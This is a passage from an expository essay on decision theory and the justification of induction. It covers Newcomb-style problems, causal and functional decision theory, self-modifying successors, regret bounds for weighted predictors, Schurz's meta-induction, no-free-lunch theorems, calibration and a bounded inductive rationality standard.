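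*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a loss that is harder to blame on poor opportunities. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box must contain $3, so for at least one of them, the buyer's credence that it contains $3 must be 1/2 or more. A causal decision theorist values that box at $1.50 or more, so he buys it. But a box he buys contains $3 only if the seller was wrong, so he gets back 75 cents on average and loses 25 cents that he could have kept by refusing both boxes.

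In a second version, the buyer can pay 20 cents the day before to avoid hearing the offer. He predicts that he would buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He would certainly have done better by keeping the 20 cents and refusing to buy. Pettigrew's objection applies to this loss too, since it arises in one carefully designed sequence. Still, a causal decision theorist has to explain why he pays to avoid an offer that he is free to turn down.

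### Utility achieved and fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares think a decision theory should be judged by the utility it achieves, meaning what an agent who uses it would get on average if she faced a problem repeatedly. They propose functional decision theory, on which an agent should ask which output of her decision-making process would have the best results, counting every place that process occurs. In Newcomb's problem she takes one box, because an accurate predictor has a model of her reasoning, and if her reasoning led to taking both boxes, the model's would too.

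They also want to avoid what they see as a mistake in evidential decision theory. In the imaginary world of the smoking lesion problem, smoking doesn't cause cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without it get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth 1,000 and avoiding the cancer 1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Causal and functional decision theorists smoke, because refraining wouldn't protect them.

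Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal decision theorist would commit to taking one box before the predictor made its prediction, but would refuse to commit to not smoking. So the two problems differ even by her standards.

Comparing the average utility of smokers and non-smokers would give what Yudkowsky and Soares consider the wrong result here. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and that 90% of those people smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. Smokers then average 109,000 and non-smokers 892,000. But Yudkowsky and Soares count smoking as the better choice, because the lesion would be just as common whatever people decided. The average would be 501,000 if everyone smoked and 500,000 if nobody did.

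Their measure therefore depends on what would have been different if the agent had reasoned differently. They let the prediction vary with her reasoning but hold the lesion fixed. The distinction is plausible, since a predictor models how a person thinks and a lesion doesn't, but it is also the central claim of functional decision theory. Causal decision theorists hold both fixed, and by their count two-boxers achieve more. Verbeek reports a similar warning from the philosopher David Velleman, who argues that almost any principle of choice can support itself if its supporters get to define success. For example, a principle of always cooperating succeeds every time if success means making an effort to cooperate.

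A measure based on earnings must also limit which problems it includes, because for any decision theory, a predictor could fine everyone who uses it. Defenders of two-boxing say that Newcomb's predictor does much the same thing by rewarding irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such rewards are possible. In their example, a predictor rewards people who always take the option that comes first in the alphabet and punishes everyone else. They call a problem unfair if it directly rewards or punishes people for how they decide. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor responds only to which boxes a person will take, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever her reasons.

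A two-boxer can reply that this distinction doesn't help her. By the time she chooses, she can't change yesterday's prediction any more than she can change how the predictor feels about her decision theory. She would have got the million if she had been a predictable one-boxer, but she could say the same about the alphabetical rule and its predictor.

The limit also excludes situations that people care about. An employer might prefer to hire people who are honest out of conviction rather than people who are honest because they have calculated that it benefits them, even if both would behave identically in the job. The way applicants make decisions then directly affects their incomes. Excluding such cases makes the comparison more even, but the comparison no longer measures everything a decision theory would earn for its user.

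Comparing decision theories on fair problems still requires weighting the problems, unless one theory does best in all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that users of causal decision theory get $979,000 less than users of evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem, but 1,000 more units of utility in the smoking lesion problem. If these are the only two problems and a dollar is worth one unit of utility, causal decision theory does better overall only if the smoking lesion problem comes up more than 979 times as often as Newcomb's problem. Functional decision theory does at least as well as both in each problem, so its supporters don't have to choose weights here.

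An example from the philosopher William MacAskill makes it doubtful that functional decision theory is best in every fair problem. A person must take one of two boxes, Left or Right, and taking Right costs $100. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times put a bomb in Left if she expected the person to take Right, and otherwise left it empty. The person learns from a note that there is a bomb in Left. Functional decision theory still requires her to take Left. People who would do so almost always find Left empty and save $100, so they do better on average. But this person knows that she is the exception and that taking Left will kill her. Supporters of functional decision theory accept the result because such exceptions are so rare. Anyone who rejects it has to deny that the average across everyone who might face a problem settles what a person should do once she knows her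 own situation.

### The successor of causal decision theory

A causal decision theorist could also replace her whole way of deciding, not just bind herself to a single choice. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) work out what she would replace it with.

They imagine an agent who will play a game against an exact copy of herself. Each player can cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent can see that any change she makes to herself will carry over to her copy, so she makes herself someone who cooperates in this game, and gets 2 instead of 1. If her first chance to change herself comes just after the copying, she turns it down. Her preferences are the same, but her copy is now a separate person whom she can no longer influence, and defecting earns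 her 1 more whatever the copy does.

The same reasoning applies to predictions. Suppose that on 1 June an agent can change how she makes decisions, and that in July she will face Newcomb's problem twice, each time with a different predictor. The first predictor studied her on 31 May and the second will study her on 2 June. Each predicts, with 99% accuracy, what she will do in July. On 1 June she can still influence the second prediction but not the first, so she makes herself someone who takes one box from the second predictor and both boxes from the first.

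| Way of deciding | Prediction of 31 May | Prediction of 2 June | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory, never changed | both boxes | both boxes | $22,000 |
| Successor adopted on 1 June | both boxes | one box | $1,001,000 |
| Successor adopted on 30 May | one box | one box | $1,980,000 |

The successor is stable because someone who has adopted it continues to evaluate everything by what her choice on 1 June could have caused. If she gets another chance to change on 10 June, she makes the same comparison and keeps her rule. But a person who changed on 30 May would have an equally stable rule and would take one box from both predictors. Each successor recommends itself, but they give different answers about the first predictor's boxes, so at most one of them can be correct.

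The date made sense when the agent adopted the successor, because it marked the limit of what she could influence, but it no longer makes sense in July, when both predictions are in the past. The predictors are equally accurate, and taking both boxes would get her an extra $1,000 with either. She treats them differently only because of what she could have affected on one day in June.

Soares and Fallenstein's main example shows why this matters for artificial agents. A researcher steals the original source code of a wealthy automated trading system and can predict its behaviour perfectly. He could release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the system paid him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident that the system would pay. The system can change how it makes decisions before he decides whether to release the virus. If it changed itself to refuse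 such demands, he could predict this from the original code and would not release the virus.

A system that uses causal decision theory would not make the change. The researcher's prediction depends on a copy of the system's old code, and the system can't influence what that copy does. By its calculation, refusing to pay would not prevent the threat and would turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein remark that such a system might pay up to $49 million to stop anyone from making it refuse. Any successor it chose would have the same weakness, because the researcher would still be working from the original code.

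They conclude that designers can't rely on a self-modifying system to correct a bad initial decision theory. The system would get better at achieving what its original theory counts as good results, but it would have no reason to change that standard. They add that evidential decision theory is unstable for similar reasons. They prefer an approach that treats a choice as affecting every place where the same reasoning occurs, including a predictor's model, though they admit that nobody has yet made this fully precise.

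A causal decision theorist could accept the calculations and deny that they show a weakness. By her measure, the successor is the best replacement available on the day she adopts it, and someone who took one box from the first predictor would be throwing away $1,000. Soares and Fallenstein judge the successor by what would happen if the copy's choice varied with the original's, an assumption she rejects. Their conclusion about self-modifying systems holds either way. If causal decision theory is wrong, a system that starts with it will keep part of the error.

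### Theories that advise against their own use

Derek Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it tells people to make themselves believe a different one, and he argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that such a theory can still be correct. Causal decision theory tells people who expect to meet predictors to replace it, so it would be wrong for them if no correct theory could do this.

Parfit borrowed an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational for a short time, so the robber's threats no longer affect him. Taking the drug is rational because it is the best way to protect his children. His actions under its influence are still irrational, and nobody would conclude that the drug gave him the correct theory of choice.

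This suggests separating the criterion for whether a choice is rational from the procedure a person uses to make it. Utilitarians similarly hold that the right action is the one with the best results, but advise people not to calculate results before every action. A defender of causal decision theory can keep it as her criterion and adopt the successor as her procedure. She then has to say that it was rational to become someone who takes one box from the second predictor, but that taking only one box in July is irrational.

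Many people find that combination uncomfortable, but insisting that a rational procedure can produce only rational choices also has odd results. Verbeek discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a millionaire will pay someone $1 million for forming a plan today to drink a mild poison tomorrow. People who always carry out their plans can win the money. On one view, this helps to show that carrying out plans is rational. Verbeek notes the reply that it shows only that believing this is profitable, and profit seems to be the wrong kind of reason for a belief.

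Parfit's example is a problem for Pettigrew's premise that choosing by a correct rule is never impermissible. The man's rationality makes him easy to threaten, which hurts him whatever he goes on to choose. To avoid such cases, Pettigrew and colleagues consider only the options a strategy picks and ignore any effect that having the strategy has on other people. The investor's rule still fails under this restriction, but causal decision theory does not, because it is the same as ordinary expected-utility maximisation in the remaining cases.

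Whether Newcomb's problem falls outside the restriction is part of the original dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor pays people for the boxes they take, so a rule earns the million through the choice it recommends. A causal decision theorist says that the predictor pays people for what they were like when she studied them, and that the million is a side effect of having the rule. They would therefore disagree about whether the causal decision theorist's plan to replace her theory counts against it, even if they agreed about every payoff.

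## Judging inductive rules by their regret

Inductive rules are easier to compare than decision theories. A forecast of rain usually doesn't affect the weather, so once the day is over, anyone can work out how every rival forecast would have scored.

### Reichenbach's defence

In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to justify induction without claiming that it will succeed. His rule, the straight rule, takes the frequency of an event so far as the estimate of its limiting frequency. This is the value, if there is one, that the observed frequency approaches and eventually stays as close to as anyone likes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument:

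1. Either the limiting frequency exists or it doesn't.
2. If it exists, the straight rule will find it, to within any margin of error, after finitely many observations.
3. If it doesn't exist, no method can find it.
4. So the straight rule finds the limiting frequency if any method does.

Unlike Black's self-supporting argument, this one does not use induction, so a counterinductivist can check it. It also counts against her rule, because if it rains on 30% of days in the long run, her estimates approach 70%.

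But infinitely many other rules pass too. If m of n days have been wet, the straight rule estimates m/n. Huber considers a rival that estimates (m + 5)/n. After 3 wet days in 10, the rival's estimate is 0.8 instead of 0.3, but after 10,000 days the two rules differ by only 0.0005. A rule that follows counterinduction for a million days and the straight rule afterwards also finds every limiting frequency. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, points out that if long-run success were enough to justify a rule's predictions, any prediction on any day would be justified, which is absurd. Reichenbach preferred the straight rule because it is simpler to use, but he didn't think this kind of simplicity had any bearing on truth.

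Huber accepts that the argument supports every converging rule and implies nothing about the next event. He treats convergence as a minimum requirement, like consistency. He also finds an aim that singles out one rule, the rule of accepting every generalisation that no observation has refuted. No rule with the same information accepts true generalisations sooner, and of the rules that accept them equally soon, none drops false ones sooner. But before anyone has seen a swan, this rule accepts both that all swans are white and that none are, so it doesn't help predict the colour of the first one.

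Reichenbach's third step has a different weakness. Suppose one dry day is followed by two wet days, four dry, eight wet, and so on. The proportion of wet days keeps swinging between about a third and two-thirds, so there is no limiting frequency, yet anyone who notices the doubling can predict every day correctly. Reichenbach replied that we could apply induction to such a person's record of success and conclude that we should rely on her. Sterkenburg notes that Reichenbach never made this idea precise.

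### Weighting predictors by their record

Computer scientists have since done so. Suppose ten predictors each give a probability of rain every day, and a forecaster sees all ten before she gives her own. The loss of a forecast is its distance from the result, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0, so a forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.3 on a wet day. The forecaster's regret is her total loss so far minus the lowest total loss among the predictors.

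For many methods, regret can grow in proportion to the number of days. If 10,000 days in a row are dry, a predictor that always forecasts rain has a regret of 10,000 compared with one that never does. Counterinduction is wrong every day from the second on, so its regret is at least 9,999. Black's rule does well on that run but badly when dry and wet days alternate. If it forecasts 0.5 after a tie, it loses 7,500 over 10,000 days, while a predictor that forecasts the alternation loses nothing.

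Copying whichever predictor has the best record doesn't guarantee low regret. Suppose one predictor always forecasts rain, the other never does, and an opponent chooses the weather. If the forecaster has to answer yes or no by a fixed method, the opponent can make her wrong on all 10,000 days. One of the two predictors must be right on at least half of those days, so her regret is at least 5,000.

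She can avoid this by giving probabilities and hedging. The standard method works as follows:

- Give each predictor a weight of 1.
- Each day, forecast the weighted average of the predictors' forecasts.
- After the result, multiply each predictor's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is its loss that day and η is a small positive number.

With N predictors, T days and η set to √(8 ln N / T), regret is never more than √((T/2) ln N). *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this theorem from a textbook by the computer scientists Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. With 10 predictors and 10,000 days, η is about 0.043, so a completely wrong forecast reduces a predictor's weight by about 4%. Total regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 a day, whatever the weather. A million predictors would raise the limit only to 263.

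The proof follows the total weight. Let F be the forecaster's total loss and B the best predictor's.

1. At the end, the total weight is at least the best predictor's own weight, e^(−ηB).
2. On a day when the forecaster loses f, the total weight is multiplied by at most e^(−ηf + η²/8). This follows from a standard inequality for averages, together with the fact that an average forecast never loses more than the average of the separate losses.
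3. The total weight starts at N, so at the end it is at most N e^(−ηF + η²T/8).
4. Combining lines 1 and 3 and taking logarithms gives F − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The chosen η makes the two terms on the right equal, at about 54 each in the example. The derivation requires no assumptions about the weather, so the limit holds even if an opponent picks each day's result after seeing the forecast. A forecaster who doesn't know how long she will continue can let η shrink over time. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proves that her regret then never exceeds √(T ln N), which is about 152 after 10,000 days.

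The guarantee is much stronger for some measures of loss, such as the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual result. With this loss, ordinary Bayesian updating produces exactly these weights, with η equal to 1. The forecaster's probability for the whole sequence of results is the average of the ten predictors' probabilities, so it is at least a tenth of the best one's. Her regret is therefore at most ln 10, or about 2.3, however long she continues. Even if she gave the best predictor a starting weight of only one in a million, her regret would be at most about 13.8. A lopsided prior did far more harm to AIXI, which saw only the results of its own actions.

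### Schurz's argument

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz calls such methods meta-induction, because they apply induction to the records of predictors. He uses them to defend ordinary induction in two steps. First, the theorem shows that weighting predictors by past success does about as well as the best available predictor, whatever happens. Second, experience shows that induction has predicted better than its rivals so far. The optimal method therefore gives induction the most weight at present, and someone who uses that method has reason to follow induction's forecasts.

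Black needed induction to infer future success from past success, but Schurz doesn't infer that induction will keep succeeding. If it starts to fail, the weights will move to whatever does better, and the forecaster's regret will stay within the limit. Pettigrew (2024), in *Gerhard Schurz's Optimality Justifications*, emphasises that the conclusion supports induction only in fields where induction has a good record.

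A counterinductivist can't make a parallel argument for her rule, which gives the most weight to the predictors that have failed most. In a long dry spell, she would move towards the predictor that always forecasts rain, and her regret would grow by nearly 1 a day. She can check this by arithmetic, without agreeing that past success is evidence of future success.

But the counterinductivist can reject the standard. If she is sure that counterinduction will do best from now on, she expects to do worse by hedging. Pettigrew describes Schurz's argument as a dominance argument about long-run average accuracy, in which weighting never does worse than any of the original predictors and sometimes does better. Over 10,000 days, however, a single predictor may beat the weighted average by as much as 107, or about 0.011 a day. The counterinductivist has a reason to accept that loss only if she cares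 how she would do in cases she is sure won't arise. Anyone less certain would probably consider it small in return for protection against being wrong every day.

Sterkenburg concludes that the argument comes "remarkably close" to justifying induction, but he adds several qualifications. One is that induction must have been much more successful than its rivals, not just the most successful. Suppose the pool contains scientific induction and 999 astrologers who all forecast the opposite. The value of η set for 10,000 days is about 0.074. If science has made 50 fewer errors than each astrologer, it has only 4% of the total weight, and the weighted average is close to the astrologers' forecast. A lead of 100 errors gives science 63% of the weight, and a lead of 200 gives it nearly all.

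The meaning of "induction" here is also unclear. If it means the straight rule, Goodman's "grue" example shows that the forecasts depend on how one describes the events. Sterkenburg suggests that the argument needs only the scientific method, whatever exactly that is, as a competitor to methods such as horoscopes. This makes the claim about past success plausible, but disputes between scientific methods would still have to be settled by comparing their individual track records. The doctor, for instance, would have to choose between her two ways of deriving a credence from her records by checking which had predicted better.

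Sterkenburg also points out that the argument supports following induction's forecast today but not a policy of always following it, since the weights may favour something else tomorrow. Most defenders of induction wanted more than that, though it may be all that a person deciding today needs. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, responds with a method meant to justify general conclusions as well as forecasts. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, questions whether the justification carries over from meta-induction to ordinary induction.

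In a sequel, *The Pool of Strategies*, Sterkenburg argues that the guarantee must still hold when people add new predictors. After any run of results, someone can write down two predictors that would have been right every time, one forecasting rain tomorrow and the other dry weather. If new predictors get credit for forecasts they never made, these two have perfect records and cancel out. If they start without a record, the forecaster needs a guarantee that covers predictors added later, which the theorem for a fixed list of ten doesn't provide.

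A fixed list has its own limit, because low regret only means doing nearly as well as the best predictor on the list. If all ten predictors lose 0.6 a day, the forecaster may lose 0.611. If dry and wet days alternate and her only predictors are "always rain" and "never rain", she can lose half a point a day with almost no regret, even though predicting the opposite of the previous day's weather would be right every time. The theorem provides no guidance on which predictors to look for.

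### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready seem to rule out any defence of induction. In the simplest case, a predictor is given the digits of a binary sequence one at a time and predicts whether the next will be 0 or 1. Averaged over all sequences of a given length, every predictor is right half the time. Among the sequences that begin with a given run of digits, the next digit is 0 in half and 1 in the other half. The prediction depends only on that run, so it is right in half of those sequences.

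The predictors also tie in a stronger sense. There are 1,024 sequences of ten binary digits. Every predictor, whether inductive or counterinductive, gets all ten digits right on exactly one of them, nine right on exactly ten, and so on.

Sceptics take this to show that logic alone gives no reason to prefer induction. Defenders of meta-induction answer that the limit on regret holds for each of those sequences. Both claims are true. The weighted forecaster's average loss over all sequences is also one half. On most sequences, no predictor does much better than chance. Over 10,000 digits, ten unrelated predictors would each get about 5,000 right, give or take 50, and the best of them would typically get about 5,077. If the forecaster's loss were 5,000, her regret would be 77, within the limit of 107. Her loss is never more than 107 above that of any of the ten, and it is sometimes thousands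 below. Her large gains come on so few sequences that they don't raise her average.

The uniform average gives every sequence the same weight, which amounts to being certain that a fair coin produces the digits. After a thousand 1s in a row, the probability of another 1 is still one half. So although the average may seem to assume nothing, anyone who adopts it has assumed that the past is no guide to the future, which is the claim in dispute.

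Another average that looks just as fair gives equal weight to every possible frequency of 1s, as Laplace did. After a thousand 1s, the probability that the next digit is also 1 is then 1,001/1,002. On this average, a predictor that expects the more common digit is right 75% of the time in the long run, and one that expects the rarer digit is right 25% of the time. Both averages treat possibilities equally but divide them up differently. Inductivists and counterinductivists have no shared reason to choose one average over the other.

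The tie also depends on how one measures success. If loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the digit, a forecaster who always says 0.5 loses 0.25 on every digit, while any forecaster who answers only 0 or 1 loses 0.5 on average. So even someone who accepts the uniform average can prefer one forecaster to another.

### A calibration test that the ignorant can pass

Regret compares a forecaster only with other predictors. An alternative is to check whether she is calibrated, which tests her against the weather alone. Dawid's theorem concerned only her certainty that she would pass this test. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that even a person who knows nothing about the weather can pass it in the long run, whatever the weather does.

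She does so by choosing her forecasts partly at random, which keeps an opponent from exploiting them in the way Oakes described. Foster later gave a simple method. Suppose she uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and looks at her record for each. Say it has rained on more than 30% of the days she forecast 30%, and on fewer than 40% of the days she forecast 40%. Today she picks one of these two forecasts at random. Rain would make the 30% record worse and the 40% record better, and dry weather would do the reverse, so she uses the sizes of the two errors to set odds that make the expected effects roughly cancel whether or not it rains. She can always find such a neighbouring pair, or a forecast whose record is already accurate, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% of days or more than 100%.

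A calibrated forecaster can therefore be useless. If dry and wet days alternate, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who correctly alternates between 0% and 100%. Comparing their squared losses distinguishes them, since the first forecaster loses 0.25 a day and the second loses nothing.

The same holds when the weather is partly a matter of chance. If the real chance of rain is p, a forecast of q has an expected squared loss of p(1 − p) + (p − q)². An informed forecaster, who says p, loses only the first term. The second term is like the penalty in Verity's calculation, except that it measures the forecast's distance from the real chance instead of from her credence. An ignorant forecaster therefore falls steadily behind an informed one, unless she gives nearly the same forecasts. She can do that by weighting other people's forecasts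 according to their records, but then her forecasts really are good. If none of the forecasters being compared is informed, the comparison shows only which of them is least bad.

### Agents who must test promises

Regret is a worse standard when results depend on what the agent does. Suppose that in every round an agent can take a sure 0.5 or a box. The box contains 1 if a perfect predictor expected her to take the sure 0.5, and is empty otherwise. If she always takes the sure 0.5, the box always contains 1, so her regret is 0.5 a round. If she always takes the box, it is always empty, and her regret is again 0.5 a round. The two policies have the same regret, though the first earns 0.5 a round and the second earns nothing.

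Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use a problem like this to argue for a different standard. An agent could keep her regret low by randomising, if the predictor couldn't foresee the result, but they find it implausible that rationality should require this. Their standard uses only rewards the agent actually receives, which lie between 0 and 1. Before each choice she estimates what she will earn. She also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which names an option and promises a reward for taking it. She must meet two conditions:

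- In the long run, her estimates don't exceed her earnings on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than her estimate infinitely often, she must keep testing it by taking the option it names, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

An agent who takes the sure 0.5 and estimates 0.5 can meet both conditions. A hypothesis may predict 1 from the box, but each time she tests it she gets nothing. She can make these tests so rare that they don't affect her average.

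Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Every hypothesis has an account, and its bid can't exceed its balance. In each round the agent follows the hypothesis with the highest bid, deducts the promised reward from its account and adds the reward she receives. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of funds. She also pays every hypothesis a small allowance. The allowance shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit, so every hypothesis can eventually afford another test. Her calculations take slightly longer than those of any hypothesis she considers, so she is never one of those hypotheses herself.

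The standard excludes the shopkeeper who abandoned the better price. She earns 0.45 per customer at the low price and would average 0.8 at the high one, so a hypothesis that recommends the high price and promises 0.75 always promises more than her estimate. She could keep rejecting it only if she tested it repeatedly and it fell short, but the tests would earn more than it promised. Her estimate must therefore rise to at least 0.75, and so must her average earnings, because she may not overestimate. If one of the hypotheses recommends the right digits, the standard also excludes the version of AIXI that gets only every third digit right because it expects a nonexistent punishment.

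The standard also excludes the obedient agent, whether or not her fear is justified, because she never tests the hypothesis that deviating earns a reward of 1. If she does deviate and it turns out to be a trap, she can still meet the standard afterwards by estimating a reward of 0, much as BayesExp would keep its guarantee. Under this theory, an agent seeks the best reward in the current round and ignores effects on later rounds, so she has no protection against traps.

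The standard is also not neutral between decision theories. Agents who meet it learn to take one box when they face Newcomb's problem repeatedly, because they earn more in the rounds when they do. A causal decision theorist would reply that the boxes in those rounds were already full, so taking only one didn't cause the higher earnings.

Like Reichenbach's defence, the standard applies only to the long run. An agent who obeys for a million rounds and then starts testing can still meet it. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limit. If an agent keeps betting on binary digits of π that are too remote to calculate, they expect her to learn eventually to treat each digit as an even bet, but they don't require her to start out that way.
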